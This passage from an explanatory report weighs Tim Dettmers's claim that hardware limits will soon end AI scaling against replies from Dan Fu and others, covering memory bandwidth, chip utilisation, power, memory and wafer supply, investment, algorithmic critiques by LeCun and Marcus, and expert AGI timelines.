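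3. Graphics processors reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Since then designers have added features that work only once: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, stacked memory, circuits that fetch blocks of data, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. Better connections between the chips in a rack or data centre will also stop helping in 2026 or 2027.
4. Better chips used to offset the exponentially growing needs of larger models. Now developers have to pay the whole increase themselves, and within one or two years it will become physically infeasible.

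Energy figures support the claim about moving data. In *Hurdles on the road to AGI* (2026), slides for a talk, the computer architect and former Stanford president John Hennessy puts a 16-bit multiplication at about 1 picojoule. Reading from the nearest cache takes 10 picojoules, from the largest cache 100, and from a separate memory chip 1,300 to 2,600. Stacked memory uses about a quarter as much energy per access as ordinary memory modules, but still hundreds of times more than the multiplication. But Dettmers exaggerates when he writes that memory fills almost the whole chip. In Google's second AI chip, the TPU v2 of 2017, memory took up 44 percent of the area and arithmetic circuits 39 percent.

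His dates for graphics processors don't fit the evidence well. Fast 16-bit arithmetic, stacked memory and tensor cores had arrived by 2017, so half the features on his list came before the supposed peak. Performance per dollar also kept growing by about 50% a year from 2023 to 2025. He may still be right that little remains to gain, since the move to 4-bit numbers is a one-time improvement.

The conclusion about scaling is the weakest part. Spending on training had long been growing faster than chips improved, so developers' costs were already rising exponentially. If chips stopped improving and spending kept growing at the same rate, training compute would still grow about 3.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold. Scaling would therefore not stop within two years unless money, electricity or some other supply ran out too.

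Engineering forecasts of this kind can go wrong. As a doctoral student, Dettmers wrote in a comment that memory chips with a few extra layers were so unreliable to manufacture that they were almost uneconomic. Leading AI chips now use memory stacks of eight or twelve layers. In the same comment, he argued that silicon could never match the brain's density of computation at 20 watts because it would overheat. That may be true, but a data centre can spread the work over a building.

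The claim in Dettmers's title also depends on his definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence). He counts a machine as AGI only if it can do everything people do, including physical work, and he expects robots to have limited impact because data about the physical world costs too much to collect. A machine that matched people at research, law and programming but couldn't fold laundry would not be AGI by his definition, though it would be strong AI as this report uses the term. Some of his reasons concern whether people would buy robots rather than whether anyone can build them. For instance, he doubts that a robot is worth buying to save two minutes of unloading a dishwasher.

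### Why producing text depends on memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. It limits how fast a language model can write for one user, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each token.

Google's TPU v7, by Hennessy's figures, can do 2.3 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. It has 192 gigabytes of memory and reads 7,370 gigabytes a second. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so for every token:

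- reading the weights takes 140 / 7,370 seconds, or 19 milliseconds;
- the arithmetic takes 1.4 × 10^11 / (2.3 × 10^15) seconds, or 0.06 milliseconds.

The user gets at most 53 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Doubling the speed of those units would barely increase the token rate.

Serving several users together makes better use of this chip's arithmetic speed. With about 310 users, arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights. But the chip also has to store intermediate results for every token of every conversation, and users can't share these. In a typical model of this size, they take up about a third of a megabyte per token, or 3.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. Only 15 such conversations fit into the 52 gigabytes left after storing the weights. With 15 conversations, the chip reads 189 gigabytes at each step,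 which takes 26 milliseconds, and uses about 4 percent of its arithmetic speed.

Between the TPU v2 and the TPU v7, arithmetic became 50 times faster, but memory bandwidth grew only 12-fold. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the v2 had to do 77 operations for every byte it read, while the v7 has to do 312. Hennessy also warns that the memory on the processor shrinks more slowly than its arithmetic circuits, and that stacking memory improves bandwidth but does not shorten the wait for an unexpected piece of data.

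Designers can partly work around limited memory bandwidth. Storing weights as 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers cuts the data to be read to a quarter. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. A small model can also draft several tokens for a large one to check in a single pass. Low bandwidth slows training much less, because training uses each weight thousands of times per read. Limited bandwidth therefore raises the cost of using a model more than it limits the size of model that developers can train. That cost matters more as companies run agents that write for hours.

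### Fu's reply: underused chips and larger clusters

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president of the computing company Together AI, answered Dettmers the same month. He accepted that computing has physical limits but denied that AI was near them. In Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), he pointed out that leading training runs use only about 20 percent of their chips' maximum arithmetic speed, and that producing text often uses less than 10 percent. The 4 percent in the example above is consistent with this.

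Engineers call this share model FLOP utilisation. Fu's examples included DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3* calculated about 37 percent for the same model. The two figures probably differ because they use different maximums. DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which its chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so 37 percent of the 16-bit maximum is 18.5 percent of the 8-bit maximum.

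Better software can recover some of the unused speed. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes how programmers took 26 days to make one AMD chip produce text from a newer DeepSeek model 110 times faster, without changing the hardware. They started from a version that produced only 20 tokens a second, so the figure doesn't show much about how much a well-tuned system could still gain. Dettmers's own work also supports Fu. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he recalls starting with a small model that could fix almost none of the bugs in a standard programming test. Correcting misspelt function names raised its score to 7 percent, closing unfinished commands raised it to 14, and further changes of this kind brought it to 24, close to the 25 percent of a leading OpenAI model.

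Developers may have left so much speed unused because finishing early was worth more to them than saving money. Trask's *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* gives the example of a company that can train a model in three months for $100 million or in eight months for $10 million. If it is racing for customers and investors, it may sensibly choose the first. If chips became scarce, it would have a strong reason to use them more efficiently.

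Raising utilisation from 20 to 60 percent triples the useful work a chip does, the same gain that chips make in under three years at their recent rate of improvement. A second tripling is impossible because no program can use more than 100 percent of a chip. Fu's main remedy is therefore another of the one-off gains that Dettmers describes. It gives developers several more years but doesn't show that growth can continue after that.

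Fu also argued that models lag behind hardware. Developers had trained the models of 2025 on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips had yet to show results. The first results came within a year. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI had trained its flagship model GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors and that 400,000 more would follow. Huang isn't a neutral source. The Next Web (2026) notes that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February and hopes to sell those chips.

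A larger computer doesn't guarantee a better product. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, recalls that OpenAI released a very large model in February 2025, announced its withdrawal in April and closed it to the public in July. The model's size evidently wasn't worth the cost, although OpenAI later used a huge cluster for Astra.

Dettmers and Fu debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (January 2026) and agreed on more than their titles suggest. Both thought AI agents were already very useful. Fu said agents could now help write kernels, the small programs that control a graphics processor and largely determine how well it uses its speed. If he is right, AI is starting to help use the idle capacity he had pointed to.

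### The limits on supply

Hennessy estimated that demand for AI computing grows fourfold a year, while the performance of a single chip about doubles. At those rates, companies need twice as many chips every year, or 32 times as many after five years, unless they train for longer. He thought designers had already made most of the easy gains from specialised chips. Continued growth therefore depends on whether the industry can keep supplying that many chips, along with the buildings, power and money they require.

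Electricity has attracted the most attention. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that follows chips and data centres, counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and expected the industry to add 50 gigawatts in 2027. Fifty gigawatts is about a tenth of average electricity use in the United States. Companies can build more power stations, and some have installed gas turbines beside their data centres, so a shortage mostly causes delay. But growth can't continue indefinitely. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) projects that at 15 percent annual growth, AI would use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050, though the paper counts all data centres as AI.

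Memory production is harder to expand quickly. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all stacked memory, which takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory. SK Hynix told investors in October 2025 that customers had already claimed its output for 2026, and in December Micron announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers so that it could supply data centres. A new memory factory takes two to three years to build. The shortage raises prices and delays AI chips, but the higher prices give the three companies a reason to expand.

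The supply of advanced processors depends mostly on TSMC. If each Blackwell chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 50 gigawatts would support 25 million of them. Each chip contains two large pieces of silicon, and about 60 such pieces fit on a wafer, so TSMC would have to process at least 830,000 wafers. That is only about 5 percent of the roughly 17 million it can process in a year, but most of its capacity is for older processes. TSMC also has to join each processor to its memory, a step that has caused shortages. More factories would solve the problem, but they would take time to build.

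Construction times limit how fast computing capacity for AI can grow. A data centre may take a year or two to build, a chip factory three or more, and a major power line up to ten. Local politics can add further delays. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis considered growth in 2028 less secure than in 2027, and called a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas the biggest risk to construction in the United States.

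Delays of this kind can make growth much slower than exponential. Suppose the industry has 100 gigawatts of AI data centres and can add at most 50 gigawatts a year. Capacity grows by 50 percent in the first year, 33 percent in the second and 25 percent in the third. It keeps growing after that, but by only 9 percent in the tenth year.

Money is the limit most likely to end growth suddenly. At a commonly quoted $40 to $50 billion per gigawatt, filling 50 gigawatts with AI equipment would cost $2 to $2.5 trillion, more than twice the nearly $1 trillion a year that companies were investing in AI. Unless investment more than doubles, much of the new space will fill up later or hold other equipment. Equipment worth $2 trillion that lasts five years loses $400 billion in value each year, and AI companies have to earn that much before paying for electricity or staff. If their income falls short,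 investors can stop funding them within months, whereas a shortage of transformers or memory only makes buyers wait.

Dettmers named three developments that would each make existing data centres worth less. Better software might let small companies match the largest ones, free models might become as cheap to run as commercial ones, or buyers might switch to other chips. The switch to other chips has begun to some extent. SemiAnalysis reported in October 2026 that Amazon's Trainium chips had become good for training as well as running models, and that DeepSeek was working closely with Huawei. Competition can ruin a company that overpaid for its chips, but it also makes computing cheaper for everyone else, so it isn't a reason to expect AI itself to stop.

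### When physical capacity runs short

Whether these limits prevent strong AI depends on how much computing it needs compared with what exists when the software is ready. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this ratio in a model of AI research that AI itself speeds up. He calls it physical headroom:

headroom = computing capacity available / capacity that AGI needs

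Both quantities refer to the moment when software would reach AGI if hardware were unlimited. For illustration, he assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much capacity as AGI and that capacity grows by 28 percent a year. In the version of the model he uses here, software alone would take about 12 years to get from AGI to superintelligence.

| Headroom | When capacity runs short | Effect |
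|---|---|---|
| 8 | never | none |
| 2 | between AGI and superintelligence | superintelligence arrives about 4 years later |
| 0.75 | before AGI | AGI arrives about 1 year later, superintelligence about 8 years later |

The delays in the table follow from his assumptions. With a headroom of 0.75, for example, capacity must grow by a third to be enough for AGI, which takes 1.15 years at 28 percent a year.

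Even in the worst of these cases, insufficient hardware delays AGI by little more than a year, though it has a much larger effect on what comes afterwards. These results depend on the numbers Burtsev chose. Capacity has recently grown severalfold a year. If it grew 3.75-fold a year, the combined growth of hardware and spending that Genewein and colleagues estimated, the one-year delay would shrink to less than three months. If AGI needed a thousand times the available capacity instead of a third more, it would arrive 28 years late at Burtsev's growth rate and about five years late at 3.75-fold growth. He presents these cases as illustrations and doesn't estimate which applies.

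### The algorithmic case: LeCun and Marcus

Other sceptics think that more hardware won't help because language models are the wrong kind of program. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, has long criticised the way these models produce one token after another. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, then

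probability that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, a 1,000-token answer is entirely correct 37 percent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never is.

The formula is right, but the assumption that a model can't recover from errors turned out to be too strong. Models now check their work, run programs to test it and go back when something fails. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks, which takes millions of tokens. If errors only accumulated, it would have failed. Software is a favourable case, however, because tests quickly show whether it works, while a model that advises on a merger or a foreign policy gets no such feedback.

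LeCun's second argument is that text alone can't teach a machine how the physical world works. About two million nerve fibres run from a child's eyes to the brain. If each carries a byte a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about 10^14 bytes, at least as much as the text used to train a large language model. He proposes training machines to predict, in abstract terms, what will happen in a scene, without predicting every pixel. Moravec had made a similar complaint about programs that reason without perceiving.

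Developers have partly answered this by training models on images, video and simulated tasks as well as text. Strong AI also may not need a child's kind of experience. People blind from birth receive none of those 10^14 bytes and still reason as well as anyone else. LeCun's argument seems stronger for robots, and therefore for AGI in Dettmers's sense, than for intellectual work.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks learn patterns from examples and become unreliable when a problem differs too much from those examples. He thinks this is why language models state falsehoods with confidence, and that more data and computing won't fix it. He would combine neural networks with programs that, like McCarthy's, handle symbols and explicit facts.

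Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, concede much of this, including that enlarging a model trained only to predict text would not be enough for AGI. But they point out that developers long ago stopped relying on that alone and now add trial-and-error training, time to reason, search and access to other programs. False statements and unreliable reasoning have become less common with each generation of models, though Genewein and colleagues leave open whether some of these problems will eventually require a different design. A language model that calls a calculator or a proof checker already resembles the combination Marcus recommends. He can count its success as support for his position, while developers see it as an extension of theirs, and performance tests will not settle which description is right.

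The paper also raises a more fundamental worry, that today's models learn from concepts people have already formed. A model trained on an equally large body of text from before Newton probably wouldn't arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. A system limited in this way might work faster than any scientist without ever finding a new way to describe the world. This is more of an obstacle to greatly superhuman intelligence than to strong AI, which doesn't have to create a new physics, since few people do.

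Algorithmic progress may also become harder, as Dettmers's rule about exponential resources implies. The chip industry needs about 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law going as it did in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that if AI systems could do the research, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would provide 18 times as many artificial researchers in about 15 months. The extra researchers would help more with thinking than with experiments, which still take time and chips. The reply also depends on AI being able to do research, which is much of what the sceptics doubt.

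### What happened after December 2025

Dettmers thought that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau in AI progress. But the best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale, kept rising, from 154.7 in December 2025 to 167 in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra set the record. That is about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the 14 or 15 a year of the preceding period.

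AI systems' work in 2026 fits the index. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, and nearly a thousand security flaws found in the Linux operating system, with draft repairs. Experts had not finished checking all the mathematics, but the list is still hard to reconcile with the idea that useful progress had stopped. Huang described Astra as AGI, which Marcus disputed. Strong AI also requires reliability across the whole range of intellectual work, which a list of successes can't establish.

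None of this refutes Dettmers's claim about hardware, because better chips are only one cause of better models. By the estimates of Genewein and colleagues, hardware accounts for only about a sixth of the growth in the logarithm of effective compute. If the index rises in step with that logarithm, the September 2026 score would have been only about two points lower had chips stopped improving in December 2025. A single unusually good or bad model could hide that difference. The models of 2026 also ran on chips designed before Dettmers wrote, so they can't show whether later chips are better.

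The index supports part of his argument. It rises by the same number of points each year while effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which is what he meant by linear progress that needs exponential resources. But a point has no fixed value in money or usefulness. A small gain on the index may turn an agent that usually fails at a day's work into one that usually succeeds, which could matter a great deal to an employer.

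In January 2026 Nvidia presented Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, with about 1.6 times as many transistors and a stated memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second, up from 8. Nearly tripling the bandwidth would help with the bottleneck that Dettmers emphasised, so it seems wrong to say that graphics processors no longer improve meaningfully. But he had allowed for better stacked memory and packaging, and his claim was about performance per cost, so it will still hold if Nvidia raises its prices as much as its speeds.

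He forecast one or two more years of scaling, which would end in December 2026 or December 2027, so the forecast hasn't failed yet. Construction plans for 2027 count against the earlier date. If the computing used for the largest training runs fell even though there was enough money and power, that would support him. A fall caused by investors losing patience would fit his predicted timing but wouldn't support his claim that scaling becomes physically infeasible.

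### Expert dates for AGI

Experts still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. The dates below come from Sarma and colleagues, Burtsev and Hennessy:

| Who | What they were asked or predicted | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Some leaders of AI laboratories, early 2026 | AGI | 2027–2030 |
| Hennessy, January 2026 | AGI, in "5–10 years?" | 2031–2036 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power | AGI | centred on the 2030s |
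| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 survey | machines better than people at every task | median 2047 |
| 205 experts on a forecasting panel | AGI, on condition that it arrives this century | median 2050, middle half 2039–2065 |
| The AI researchers in the 2023 survey | machines able to do every job | median 2116 |

Hennessy thought that enlarging existing models was unlikely to be enough. He expected obstacles in both hardware and algorithms, but still guessed that people would overcome them within ten years.

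The researchers' median date for machines better than people at every task was 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before, and their median date for the automation of every job was 48 years earlier. These shifts show that opinion followed recent progress and that the respondents had no firm basis for their earlier dates. The 2023 survey also came before most of the results discussed here. Sarma and colleagues report that changing the wording of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

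Definitions make a larger difference. The same researchers expected every job to be automated 69 years after machines outperform people at every task, although a machine that does every task better should be able to do every job. Employers would take time to adopt such machines, which may explain part of the gap, but much of it probably comes from how people respond to the two questions.
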